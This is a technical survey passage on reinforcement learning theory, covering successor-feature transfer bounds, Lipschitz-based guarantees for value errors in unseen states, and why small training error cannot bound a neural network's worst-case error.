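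New tasks can also lead the agent into unseen states. For example, a robot may have learned to drive from the front door to the kitchen on one task and from the front door to the garage on another. If a new task rewards visiting both, GPI might take the robot to the kitchen first and then follow the garage policy from there, through a passage that neither policy used in training. The garage policy's successor features in that passage are extrapolations, even though the building has not changed.

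Later theory still takes the approximation error as given. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, bounds the loss of a policy on a new task by the error of its successor features. *SF-DQN* (2024) instead analyses training, and gives a convergence analysis with generalisation guarantees for successor features learned by deep networks. It leaves learning the features φ with a network to future work.

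The original experiments tested new tasks in a familiar environment. In the first experiment, an agent crossed four rooms and picked up or avoided objects of three classes, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps over 250 tasks. Successor features with GPI more than doubled the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies. That method's return was about twice that of plain Q-learning. In the second experiment, a simulated two-joint arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions and also improved on the other 8. Both experiments support the idea that old policies help on new tasks, but neither measured the largest value error over all states.

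### Rewards that the features can't express

A new task's reward may not be a weighted sum of the features at all. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extended the guarantee to arbitrary reward functions. Let r be the actual reward of the new task, rᵢ a stand-in that the features can express, and rⱼ the reward of an old task. The agent computes its GPI policy for the stand-in and uses it on the actual task. Its loss is at most

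2/(1−γ) · (‖r − rᵢ‖ + minⱼ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖ + ε),

where ‖·‖ here means the largest absolute difference over all states and actions. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the actual reward everywhere, the bound of 6 in the earlier example rises to 8.

The new term has the same weakness as ε. An agent usually finds the weights by regression on rewards it has observed, which makes the average error small on those transitions, but in an unseen state the actual reward could be far from the stand-in.

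The same work also simplifies the choice of features by using the rewards of a few base tasks. If the original features are weighted sums of these rewards, the rewards can express every task that the features could. With these rewards as features, each component of ψ is the ordinary action value of an old policy on one of the base tasks. Any method that bounds the error of ordinary action values in unseen states would therefore also bound the error of these successor features.

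For the wider family of methods that act on new rewards without further training, Di Ventura and colleagues similarly split the total error into three parts, due to inference, reward and approximation. The approximation part corresponds to ε.

### Networks that also generalise over tasks

GPI can only choose among policies in its library, which may all be poor for the new task. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a traveller who arrives in a new city. The traveller can go straight to the best coffee place or the best restaurant, or first take a small penalty to look for places that serve both. The library contains one policy for a traveller who wants only coffee and one for a traveller who wants only food. Neither policy searches, so GPI doesn't search either, even with exact successor features. For a traveller who wants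 both equally, with weights of about (0.71, 0.71), going straight to either place gives a reward of 0.71, while a place that serves both would give close to 1.

They address this with a network that takes a description of the policy as an extra input. They describe a policy by the weights z of a task for which it is optimal, so the network outputs ψ̃(s, a, z) and the estimated value on a task w is ψ̃(s, a, z) · w. The agent can then estimate the successor features of a policy it has never trained, including one meant for the new task itself.

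Let C be the set of policy descriptions that GPI chooses among. For a new task w′, the bound becomes

2/(1−γ) · (φ_max · min over z in C of ‖w′ − z‖ + ‖w′‖ · max over z in C of e(z)),

where e(z) is the largest error of ψ̃ for policy z over all states and actions. (Borsa and colleagues print the second term outside the factor 2/(1−γ), but the theorem they cite as proof has it inside.)

Adding w′ to C makes the task distance zero. In the running example, with ‖w′‖ = 1, this lowers the bound from 6 to 2 if the network is as accurate for the new policy as for the old ones. If its error for the new policy is 0.5, the bound rises to 20 and is vacuous. The bound depends on the largest error among the policies in C, so one badly estimated policy weakens the guarantee for the whole set.

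The network now has to generalise to both new states and new policies. Its accuracy for unfamiliar z depends on how smoothly the successor features vary between policies and on whether the network has captured that variation. A small error for the training policies doesn't bound e(z) for another policy, even in states that the agent has visited often.

Borsa and colleagues trained such a network in a simulated 3D room with four types of object. Each of the four training tasks rewarded one type, and the test tasks mixed them, sometimes with negative rewards, which never appeared in training. The agents did well on the test tasks without further learning. But adding the new task to the training tasks in C sometimes gave worse results than using the training tasks alone, especially when rewards were negative. Borsa and colleagues think approximation errors are a very likely cause, which would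 fit the bound. When they trained on a wider range of policy descriptions, the network's policy for the new task, used alone, almost matched GPI over the training tasks.

### When the transitions change too

Successor features depend on the transitions, so they go out of date when the transitions change. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (Abdolshah, Le and colleagues, 2021) extends the GPI bound to tasks that differ in both rewards and transitions. The method models the successor features with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a standard deviation with each prediction. It treats data from the old environments as noisy measurements of the new one.

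This model produces an ε that is a multiple of the standard deviation and holds for all states and actions with a chosen probability. For a maze with 400 state–action pairs and 1,000 observations in the new environment, the formula gives an ε of about 6.8 standard deviations at 95% confidence. The guarantee holds only if the Gaussian process describes the true successor features and the assumed noise matches the difference between the environments. In the paper's maze experiment, the noise variance was set to 0.1 by hand.

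*Robust Successor Features*, published in September 2026, uses a different assumption. Transition probabilities, like rewards, are weighted sums of known features:

P(s′ | s, a) = F(s, a, s′) · p,

where F is the same for every task and the weights p are specific to one. A robot on floors with different amounts of friction might fit this form. The method learns a matrix τ that combines with the new task's p and w to give an estimated value, p · τ · w. The estimate uses the new transitions for the first step and the old task's transitions afterwards, so it is exact only if the two agree.

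Let z and q be an old task's reward and transition weights. The mismatch κ between the old and new transitions is a constant times ‖p − q‖, capped at 2. It is an upper limit on how much the next-state probabilities differ in any state, and so plays the role of ε_T in the simulation lemma. The loss of the GPI policy is at most 2/(1−γ) times the sum of three terms:

- φ_max · min (‖w − z‖ + κ‖z‖/(1−γ)), for the nearest old task;
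- γφ_max‖w‖/(1−γ)² · max κ, for the old task with the most different transitions;
- ‖w‖ρ, where ρ is the largest error in τ over all states, actions and old tasks.

If all the tasks share the same transitions, κ is zero and the bound reduces to the earlier one for rewards. The second term takes the maximum because any task in the library can determine the action, so a single old task with very different transitions weakens the guarantee. Including the factor in front, this term grows with the cube of the effective horizon.

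In the running example, with weight vectors of length 1, ρ = 0.05 and the same κ for every old task, the bound is 6 + 16,000κ. If 1% of the probability moves at each step, κ is at least 0.02 and the bound is at least 326, although the loss can't exceed 20. The bound is below 20 only if κ is under 0.0009. Much of this looseness comes from the bound itself. If the expected rewards are unchanged and 1% of the probability moves, Lobel and Parr's tight bound limits the loss from reusing an old optimal policy to 6.4.

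Any finite MDP satisfies the linearity assumption if every possible transition gets its own feature, but the assumption is only useful in practice if a few features are enough. The paper takes both sets of features as known and leaves learning them to later work. According to the paper, the linearity assumption may fail in complex environments with continuous states or actions, such as robot control.

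The experiments used a three-by-four grid with one blocked cell, a good exit worth 1 and a bad exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with some probability and otherwise slips sideways. This setup fits the linear form with two features, one for moves that succeed and one for moves that slip. The full model was trained on four environments, each pairing a success probability of 0.65 or 0.95 with a step reward of −0.02 or −0.2. It was tested on 620 such combinations, including those four, and the agent received the true weights for each. The baseline was a universal successor features network trained on the same four environments. There were also two ablations, one that varied only the rewards and one that varied only the transitions.

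| Model | Training environments | Mean error of Q | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | 4 | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Universal successor features | 4 | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Only rewards vary | 2 | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Only transitions vary | 2 | 0.263 | 91.3% |

Policy accuracy is the share of states in which the model chooses the optimal action. The comparison with the baseline is cleaner than the one with the ablations, since each ablation had only two training environments, and less varied training may explain part of why they did worse. The theorem can't explain the good results, because at a success probability of 0.8 every training environment has a κ of at least 0.3, and for a κ of that size the bound in the running example is about 4,800.

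The value errors are averages over a grid small enough for an agent to visit every cell in training. Although most of the tasks were new, the states were not, so the averages don't give a value for ρ in unseen states. They also don't predict how well the agent will act. The model trained on tasks where only the transitions varied had the largest value errors but the second-best policy accuracy, because its values were often the wrong size while the best action still had the highest value.

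## When does closeness to a seen state bound the error at an unseen one?

The transfer theorems assume an error limit ε. One way to get it is to limit how fast both the true and the learned values change between neighbouring states. A prediction that is accurate in one state then can't be far wrong in the states close to it. The steeper the two value functions are, the smaller the range of states over which a given error limit is guaranteed.

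### The nearest-neighbour bound

A function is Lipschitz if its outputs never differ by more than a fixed multiple L of the distance between the inputs. The smallest such L, the function's steepest slope, is its Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates the condition by showing the function's graph between two straight lines with slopes L and −L.

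Let s be an unseen state, s′ a seen one and d(s, s′) the distance between them. Adding and subtracting the values at s′ gives

V̂(s) − V(s) = [V̂(s) − V̂(s′)] + [V̂(s′) − V(s′)] + [V(s′) − V(s)].

If L_V is the Lipschitz constant of the true values and L_V̂ that of the learned ones, the outer brackets are at most L_V̂ and L_V times the distance. Therefore

|V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ |V̂(s′) − V(s′)| + (L_V + L_V̂) · d(s, s′).

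In the corridor with data from B and C, the unseen cell A is one cell away from B. The true values at A, B and C change by at most 0.1 per cell, and so does the fitted line 0.7 + 0.1x. The line's error at B is zero, so its error at A is at most 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The actual error is 0.01. The curve with c = 10 fits B and C equally well but drops by 19.9 between A and B, so its bound at A is 20. Its actual error there is 19.99.

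An agent that arrives in s can compute V̂(s), so it can use the actual difference |V̂(s) − V̂(s′)| instead of bounding it with L_V̂. That constant matters for a guarantee given in advance, over states that nobody has yet fed to the network. The agent can't avoid L_V in the same way, because V(s) is unknown.

If every state lies within distance h of a seen state whose error is at most ε₀, the worst-case error is at most ε₀ + (L_V + L_V̂)h. The transfer theorems require a worst-case bound like this, but getting one takes a lot of data. Suppose a state consists of n numbers between 0 and 1, distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, and both Lipschitz constants are 10. Keeping the second term to at most 0.5 requires h ≤ 0.025, which takes at least 20ⁿ seen states. That is 400 states for n = 2, 160,000 for n = 4 and about 10 trillion for n = 10.

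### When the true value function is Lipschitz

Two properties of the task limit L_V. Let L_r be the most that the reward can change per unit of distance between two states, for the same action. Let L_p be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the gap between two states when the agent takes the same action in both. If transitions are random, the gap after the step is the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. When γL_p is below 1, the optimal value function satisfies

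L_V ≤ L_r / (1 − γL_p).

*A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) derives this by following value iteration, and *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same for the optimal action values. Value iteration starts from a value of zero everywhere, which has slope 0. Each sweep replaces a state's value with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value. The reward adds a slope of at most L_r, and the next value adds at most γL_p times the previous slope. Choosing the best action doesn't increase the slope, because the maximum of several functions is never steeper than the steepest of them. The slope after many sweeps is therefore at most L_r(1 + γL_p + (γL_p)² + …), which equals the formula L_r/(1 − γL_p) if γL_p is below 1.

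For γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 10, and the formula gives:

| L_p | γL_p | Bound on L_V | Distance at which L_V · d reaches 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 0.945 | 18 | 0.55 |
| 1.1 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 1.08 | none | – |

Beyond the distance in the last column, the nearest-neighbour bound is vacuous even if the network is exact at s′ and its output is constant. The formula requires L_p to be below 1/γ, which is 1.11 at γ = 0.9 and 1.01 at γ = 0.99. With a long horizon, it therefore applies only to tasks in which paths from neighbouring states hardly separate.

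Like ε_R and ε_T in the simulation lemma, L_r and L_p are maxima over all states, so an upper limit on them has to come from outside the logs, such as the robot's physics or the simulator's source code.

For a fixed policy, Dann and colleagues prove a version of the bound in which L_p + L_πL_a replaces L_p, where L_π is how fast the policy's action changes between states and L_a is how far the next state moves per unit change in the action. With L_p = 1, L_a = 0.1 and L_π = 2, the sum is 1.2, and at γ = 0.9 this version gives no bound. A policy that switches abruptly between two actions has no finite L_π. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives an example in which such a switch makes the policy's value function jump. The optimal value function does not jump this way when the action values are continuous, because an optimal policy switches where both actions are equally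 good. A policy based on slightly wrong values may switch somewhere else.

### Beyond the threshold

When γL_p exceeds 1, closeness can still give a weaker guarantee. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (Harder and Peitz, 2024) studies a fixed policy on a bounded state space with a Lipschitz reward. Let L be the largest factor by which one step under the policy can increase the distance between two states. If L is above 1/γ, the values of two states a distance d apart differ by at most a constant times d^β, with β = ln(1/γ)/ln L. The distance between the paths from those states may grow at every step, but it can't exceed the diameter of the state space, and by the time it gets that large, discounting has reduced the weight of the remaining rewards.

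At γ = 0.9 and L = 1.2, β is about 0.58. If the state space has diameter 1 and the reward has slope 1, the formula allows the values of two states 0.01 apart to differ by up to 1.5. With L = 1, the limit would be 0.1. Reducing the 1.5 limit to 0.15 would require a seen state more than 50 times closer.

Some value functions are this steep. In one example, the state is a number x between 0 and 1, the reward is x and the next state is x^L. An agent that starts at exactly 1 stays there and collects the maximum reward forever, but one that starts any lower drifts towards 0. For L above 1/γ, the value function's slope grows without limit as x approaches 1.

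Harder and Peitz also show that a little Gaussian noise in every step makes the value function differentiable if the reward is bounded and differentiable. The slope can still be very large. For a one-dimensional state, γ = 0.9, values between 0 and 10, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, their formula allows a slope of up to about 360.

### Contact, falls and other jumps

Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step until it falls, and γ = 0.9. A state from which it can keep walking forever has a value of 10, and one from which it falls at once has a value close to 0. If these states differ by a millimetre in the position of a foot at the edge of a stair, L_V is at least about 10 per millimetre. An unseen state from which the robot falls may well have a safe state as its nearest seen neighbour.

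Banjanin and Burden (2017), in *Nonsmooth optimal value and policy functions in mechanical systems*, simulated a two-legged robot and recorded how its final body angle varied with its initial body angle. The final angle had kinks in a landing manoeuvre and jumps in a take-off manoeuvre. The optimal values had the same kinks and jumps, although the cost functions were smooth. The nearest-neighbour bound still holds across a kink, because the slope on each side is finite, but it doesn't apply across a jump, where there is no finite Lipschitz constant L_V.

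In Banjanin and Burden's examples, the problem arises when both feet make or break contact at the same moment. They warn against ignoring such states, even though these typically occupy no volume in the state space. When n contacts occur almost together in each of k strides, the smooth region can split into as many as (n!)^k pieces, which is 13,824 for four feet and three strides. The state space stays the same size, so the pieces become more tightly packed as their number grows.

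It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) acknowledges that grazing contacts can leave the slope of the action values undefined, but reports no substantial limitation, because a finite slope describes the values well enough at the scale on which the agent explores. That is a good reason to expect learning to work, but it doesn't bound the error in a particular state next to an edge. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses a similar slope condition for a safety value function. It notes that contacts may make the resulting bound weak, and that the condition isn't guaranteed to hold in the compressed states that a learned world model produces.

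The available actions can also change abruptly between nearby states. For example, a robot can open a door only when it is within arm's reach. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) therefore requires every action in one state to have a close counterpart in neighbouring states. An engineer who knows where abrupt changes occur can still apply the bound between states on the same side of each change.

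### Measuring distance by behaviour

The bound also depends on the choice of distance. The blue corridor is far from the grey one in pixels but has the same values. Lehnert and Littman (2018), in *Transfer with Model Features in Reinforcement Learning*, use bisimilarity, a form of equivalence that ignores appearance. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. In their example grid, the reward depends only on the column, so all cells in a column are bisimilar.

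Exact equivalence fails as soon as two rewards differ slightly. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup therefore introduced bisimulation metrics in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2004), which give a degree of difference. With suitable weights, the distance between states s and t is the solution of

d(s, t) = max over actions a of { |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · W_d(s, t, a) },

where W_d is the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions of s and t after action a, measured with d itself. The optimal values of two states never differ by more than this distance, so L_V is at most 1 and there is no condition on L_p. Jumps cause no difficulty either, because a safe state and a falling state are far apart in this metric even when a millimetre separates them.

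The distance between two states can be much larger than the difference in their values. In the corridor, stepping right gives a reward of 1 from C, which leads to R, and 0 from B, which leads to C. A second step right then gives 0 from R and 1 from C. The distance between B and C is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, although their values differ by only 0.1 and no value in the corridor exceeds 1. The metric adds the sizes of the two reward differences, but the differences have opposite signs and nearly cancel in the values.

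The learned function also has to respect the metric. Grey A and blue A are at distance zero, so a network that outputs 0.81 for one and 3 for the other has no finite L_V̂. Lehnert and Littman address this by learning features that are nearly equal for bisimilar states. If the features predict rewards to within ε_r and discounted future features to within ε_ψ, the error of the resulting action values is at most

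ε_r/(1−γ) + ε_ψ(1+γ)R/(1−γ)²,

where R is the largest reward weight in the learned model. At γ = 0.9 and R = 1, errors of 0.01 in both give a bound of 2. But ε_r and ε_ψ are maxima over all states, and in the paper's experiments the training objective uses the full table of rewards and transitions.

The bisimulation distance from an unseen state s to any other state depends on the rewards and next states that follow from s, which are unknown. A network can be trained to predict these distances from images, but its prediction for an unseen blue corridor is again an extrapolation. Paint may have had no effect in the training building, but blue may mark a wet floor in the next one. Using the metric in an unseen state therefore requires knowing which features of the state affect rewards and movement.

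### Closeness between tasks

Closeness can also mean closeness between two tasks at the same state. Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that faces a series of tasks with the same states and actions. The simulation lemma compares one policy on two tasks, whereas they compare the optimal values of the two tasks, which may belong to different policies. For each state and action they define a one-step mismatch,

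D(s, a) = |r_T(s, a) − r_S(s, a)| + γ Σ V*_S(s′) |P_T(s′ | s, a) − P_S(s′ | s, a)|,

where V*_S is the optimal value function of the source task. The distance between the tasks at (s, a) then solves

Δ(s, a) = D(s, a) + γ Σ P_T(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Δ(s′, a′).

This is again a Bellman equation with the mismatch as the reward, but for an agent that maximizes it. The optimal action values in the two tasks differ by at most Δ(s, a). Swapping the tasks gives a second bound, and the smaller of the two applies. If the reward at R in the corridor halves, the mismatch is 0.5 for the step from C into R and zero elsewhere. At A, Δ for stepping right is 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405, which is exactly how much the value falls.

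RMax, an older exploration algorithm, assigns every action the maximum value, 1/(1−γ), until the agent has tried it enough times. Lipschitz RMax instead uses the old task's value plus the distance as the upper limit on the new task's value, whenever that sum is smaller. With high probability, the limit is never below the true optimal value, so the agent doesn't wrongly dismiss a good action.

Where the agent lacks data on either task, the algorithm has to assume the largest possible mismatch. This mismatch can be 19 at γ = 0.9, which is useless when no value exceeds 10. The user can supply a smaller limit. If D is known to be at most 0.1 everywhere, Δ is at most 0.1/(1−0.9) = 1, even in states the agent has never visited on the new task.

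Lecarpentier and colleagues tested the method on an 11-by-11 grid with three goal cells in one corner. Across tasks, the goals' rewards varied from 0.8 to 1 and the chance of slipping from 0 to 10%. The agent faced 15 tasks drawn from a set of five, with 2,000 episodes each. Lipschitz RMax began to benefit from earlier tasks on the second task, and a rival method, MaxQInit, on the twelfth. Using the smaller of the two methods' limits worked best, and transfer never made Lipschitz RMax worse than plain RMax.

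Stricter limits on the mismatch sped up learning. On a new task, the agent typically began with high returns, then explored poor regions, and finally settled on the best policy. These results show that a valid upper limit can reduce exploration in a small world with similar tasks. They don't measure prediction errors in unseen states, and an upper limit alone doesn't show that a state is good.

### The slope of the network itself

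The remaining constant, L_V̂, is a property of the learned function V̂, whose parameters are all known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that every feed-forward network made of standard layers, other than attention layers, is Lipschitz, but that ordinary training leaves the value of the constant unknown.

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is hard even for small ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the problem is NP-hard for two layers, so no algorithm is fast on all such networks unless P = NP. For three layers, even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) shows that exact computation stays hard for networks with one hidden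 layer whose output weights are all 1, although minimising such a network is easy. For deep ReLU networks that take a single number as input, *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) rules out a fast approximation within a factor below 22/21, again unless P = NP.

These are worst-case results, and upper bounds are easy to obtain. The simplest is the product of the layers' largest stretch factors, which *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) uses for a network that predicts action values. The product is loose because it assumes every layer stretches the same direction most. If one layer multiplies only the first coordinate by 10 and the next multiplies only the second by 10, the product is 100, but no input change grows more than tenfold.

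In an extreme case from *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025), a network with 30 layers of 128 units had a product bound of about 31 billion, while its actual slope at the point examined was 0.0015. This ratio overstates how loose the product is as a global bound if the network is steeper elsewhere. The paper's method computes certified bounds for a region around a chosen point, and these approached the actual slope there only when the region was very small. For a much smaller network, trained on handwritten digits with a penalty on steep slopes, the product bound was 236. The local bounds certified that network's answers over distances averaging 6.14 times as large. If a value network had a constant of 236 and values between 0 and 10, the L_V̂ term alone would make the nearest-neighbour bound vacuous at a distance of about 0.04.

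LipSDP, which uses semidefinite programming, gives much tighter global bounds than the product but becomes too slow for large networks. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) derives formulas that avoid this optimisation and still improve on an earlier fast method. Sampling slopes at many points takes even less computation. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes a method that estimates the steepest slope statistically from such samples, but the estimate is not a certificate because it can miss a steep region between them.

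Designers can also build a limit on the slope into the network. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) keeps the simple product and tightens it by changing the activation function and the training method. But a limit that is too low prevents the network from fitting the data. Suppose two seen states are 0.5 apart and their true values differ by 5. If the network's slope is at most 1, its outputs for the two states differ by at most 0.5, so its errors there add up to at least 4.5.

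## Why does low training error not bound a network's error everywhere?

In the corridor, curves that fitted the data exactly could take any value at the unseen cell. Likewise, adding a few units to a neural network can change its prediction at any unseen state by any amount without changing its outputs on the training data.

### Adding a unit that the training data can't detect

A ReLU unit computes max(0, w·x − b), where x is the input, w is a list of weights and b is a threshold. Its output is zero on one side of a flat boundary and rises steadily on the other.

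Suppose each state is a single number x, and a network fits its training values at x = 0, 1 and 2 and predicts 5 at x = 4. Adding a unit that outputs c·max(0, x − 3) doesn't change the training predictions, because the unit is zero at 0, 1 and 2. At x = 4 the unit equals c, so the prediction becomes 5 + c, which is 100 for c = 95 and 0 for c = −5.

The same trick works with any number of inputs if the query lies outside the convex hull of the training inputs. The separating hyperplane theorem then gives a w and b for which w·x is below b for every training input and above b for the query. The unit c·max(0, w·x − b) is zero on all the training data, and c sets how much the output changes at the query. In a deep network, one further ReLU per layer can carry max(0, w·x − b) to the final layer, because a ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. Balestriero and colleagues found that almost every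 new input lies outside the hull when the inputs are images.

Gradient descent can't correct such a unit, because it changes a weight according to how much the change would reduce the training loss, and small changes to this unit have no effect on the loss. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would shrink c towards zero. But that would only return the prediction to 5, which the data support no more than 100.

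Inside the hull, three units are enough. For a query at 1.5, add

4c · [max(0, x − 1.25) − 2 max(0, x − 1.5) + max(0, x − 1.75)].

Three units can add to a network's output a tent that rises from zero at 1.25 to c at 1.5 and falls back to zero at 1.75, leaving the predictions at the training inputs 1 and 2 unchanged. With more inputs, the same construction works along any direction w in which no training input has the same w·x as the query. Almost every direction qualifies because there are only finitely many training inputs, and a narrow enough tent around the query's w·x is zero at all of them. So three units can change the prediction in any unseen state, inside or outside the convex hull of the training inputs, without changing the training error.

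The construction needs steep slopes, which a low Lipschitz constant would rule out. A tent of height 10 with the width above has a slope of 40.

The tent can also be in the true values rather than the learned ones. If the true value drops sharply between two training states, as it does for a walking robot near the edge of a stair, the network can have a large error there even with a training method that favours smooth functions and might never produce a tent in the network.

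### What a small average error guarantees

Statistical learning theory does give a guarantee, but for the average error. Suppose the training inputs are m independent draws from some distribution, errors lie between 0 and 1, and the fitting method picks one of N possible functions. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of these functions has an average error over the whole distribution within

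√( ln(2N/δ) / (2m) )

of its average error on the training data. A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^16,000 functions. With a million samples and δ = 0.05, the gap is then at most 0.075, whichever of these functions training picks.

An average of this kind limits how common large errors are. If the average error is 0.001, errors above 0.1 occur in at most 1% of draws. The average doesn't show where those errors are, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value may end up in the states that have them. A million more images of grey corridors would tighten the bound on the average error but leave the error in a blue corridor unbounded, because blue corridors have no weight in the average.

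Other results extend the average guarantee to a different test distribution. They usually assume that the true and learned functions are both Lipschitz, and add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, point out that such bounds are only meaningful for small shifts. If each of d inputs lies between 0 and 1 in training and between 0 and 1 + δ in testing, the distance between the distributions is proportional to δ√d, so for the same δ it is ten times as large with 100 inputs as with one. The penalty also does not shrink as training data accumulate, so the bound for the test distribution would stay above zero even if the error on the training distribution fell to zero.

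### Worst-case accuracy needs exponentially many samples

A better training method can't solve the problem in general. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, proved this in a setting that is generous to the learner. The true function is itself a ReLU network, with d inputs between 0 and 1, L layers of width at most 3d, and no weight larger than c in size. The learner knows all this and has unlimited computing time. It may ask for the function's exact value at m points, and may choose each point after seeing the earlier answers. If it can reconstruct every such network with a worst-case error of at most ε, then

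m ≥ (Ω/(32d))^d · ε^(−d), where Ω = c^L · (3d)^(L−1) / 48.

For ε = 1/1024 this simplifies to m ≥ 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2)). With c = 1, the minimum number of samples is:

| Inputs d | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 5,184 | 240 million |
| 5 | 24 million | 2 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10³⁰ |
| 10 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10³² | 7 × 10⁷⁶ |

For d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, the formula gives about 10¹⁶⁰ samples, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The network has only about 11,000 weights.

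The proof uses tents again, this time ones that are zero outside a small cube. Dividing the input space into more than m such cubes leaves at least one without any of the m samples. If the true function is zero everywhere, the learner receives m zeros. It would have received the same zeros if the true function had been the tent on the empty cube, so it has to give the same answer in both cases, and in one of them it is wrong by at least half the tent's height. Choosing the points one at a time doesn't help, because the learner sees only zeros and has no information to guide its next choice. Choosing them at random doesn't help much either, since with twice as many cubes as samples, at least half the cubes contain no sample. Most of the technical work is showing how tall a tent the limits on the weights allow.

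Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound of the form C^d · ε^(−d). They use a crude method that rebuilds the function from samples as a set of flat pieces, relying on the Lipschitz constant implied by the limits on the weights. The two bounds differ, and Berner and colleagues suspect that neither is quite optimal. But both grow as ε^(−d), as did the number of seen states in the nearest-neighbour bound, so knowing that the target is a small network doesn't remove the need to cover the space.

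If only the average error has to be small, the number of samples needs to grow only polynomially with the dimension d. In ten dimensions, a cube with sides of 0.1 fills a ten-billionth of the space, so a tent-shaped error confined to it barely affects the average.

The same paper shows the gap in a trained network with a single input. The target was log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x) for x between −0.5 and 0.5, and the training data were 1,000 random samples. The network's average error was 0.0028 and its worst error was 0.19, about 68 times as large. The samples were about 0.001 apart on average, so hardly any test point was far from the data. In another 8,640 runs, networks learned from samples from 40 randomly generated networks with one or three inputs. Worst-case errors were again clearly above the averages. With one input, the worst-case errors seemed to level off as the sample grew from 100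 to 100,000. In the example the paper plots, the cause was narrow spikes in the target that fell between the samples.

Later work extends the lower bounds. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies the usual least-squares fitting on noisy data. The paper limits the size of the weights and outputs to exclude networks that fit the noise with ever steeper wiggles. Even so, the rate at which the worst-case error falls slows sharply as the number of input dimensions grows, even when the average error falls at the best possible rate. The paper suggests smooth activation functions to lessen the problem. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) describes functions for which the error can fall quickly as weights are added to the network, but not correspondingly quickly as samples are added. A small network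 can therefore approximate such a function well even though no practical amount of data would be enough to find that network.

### Counting the informative states

Reinforcement learning theory has its own measure of how far data determine a function elsewhere. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, call it the eluder dimension. Fix a class of functions and a tolerance ε. An input x is ε-dependent on earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if any two functions f and g in the class that satisfy

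√( Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² ) ≤ ε

also differ by at most ε at x. Otherwise x is ε-independent, which means that two functions can nearly agree on all the earlier inputs and still disagree at x. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which each input is independent of those before it, at some fixed tolerance of at least ε. The name comes from an imagined opponent, the eluder, who picks the inputs and tries to keep the learner ignorant for as long as possible.

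For linear functions, the opponent soon runs out of inputs. Two points fix a straight line, and d points with independent features fix all the weights of a linear function of d features. This is why Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, compare the eluder dimension to the dimension of a vector space. Allowing approximate agreement adds a factor only logarithmic in 1/ε.

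Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) show in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* that even the class of single ReLU neurons has eluder dimension at least (R/(4ε))^(d/2), when inputs have length at most 1 and each neuron's weights and bias together have length at most R. Their proof is a version of the added unit above. They place many points on a sphere, no two of them too close together, so that for each point there is a neuron that outputs ε there and zero at all the others. A neuron that outputs zero at every point checked so far may therefore still output ε at the next. Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) independently found a similar bound, of order ε^(−(d−1)), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*.

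An explicit formula for linear functions in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) allows a comparison. For ε = 0.01 and weights of length at most 1:

| Inputs d | Linear function, at most | One ReLU neuron, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112 | 25 |
| 10 | 556 | 9.8 million |
| 20 | 1,111 | 95 trillion |

Even for disagreements as large as ε = R/8, about 9% of the largest output such a neuron can have, the lower bound is 2^(d/2), or about 10¹⁵ for 100 inputs.

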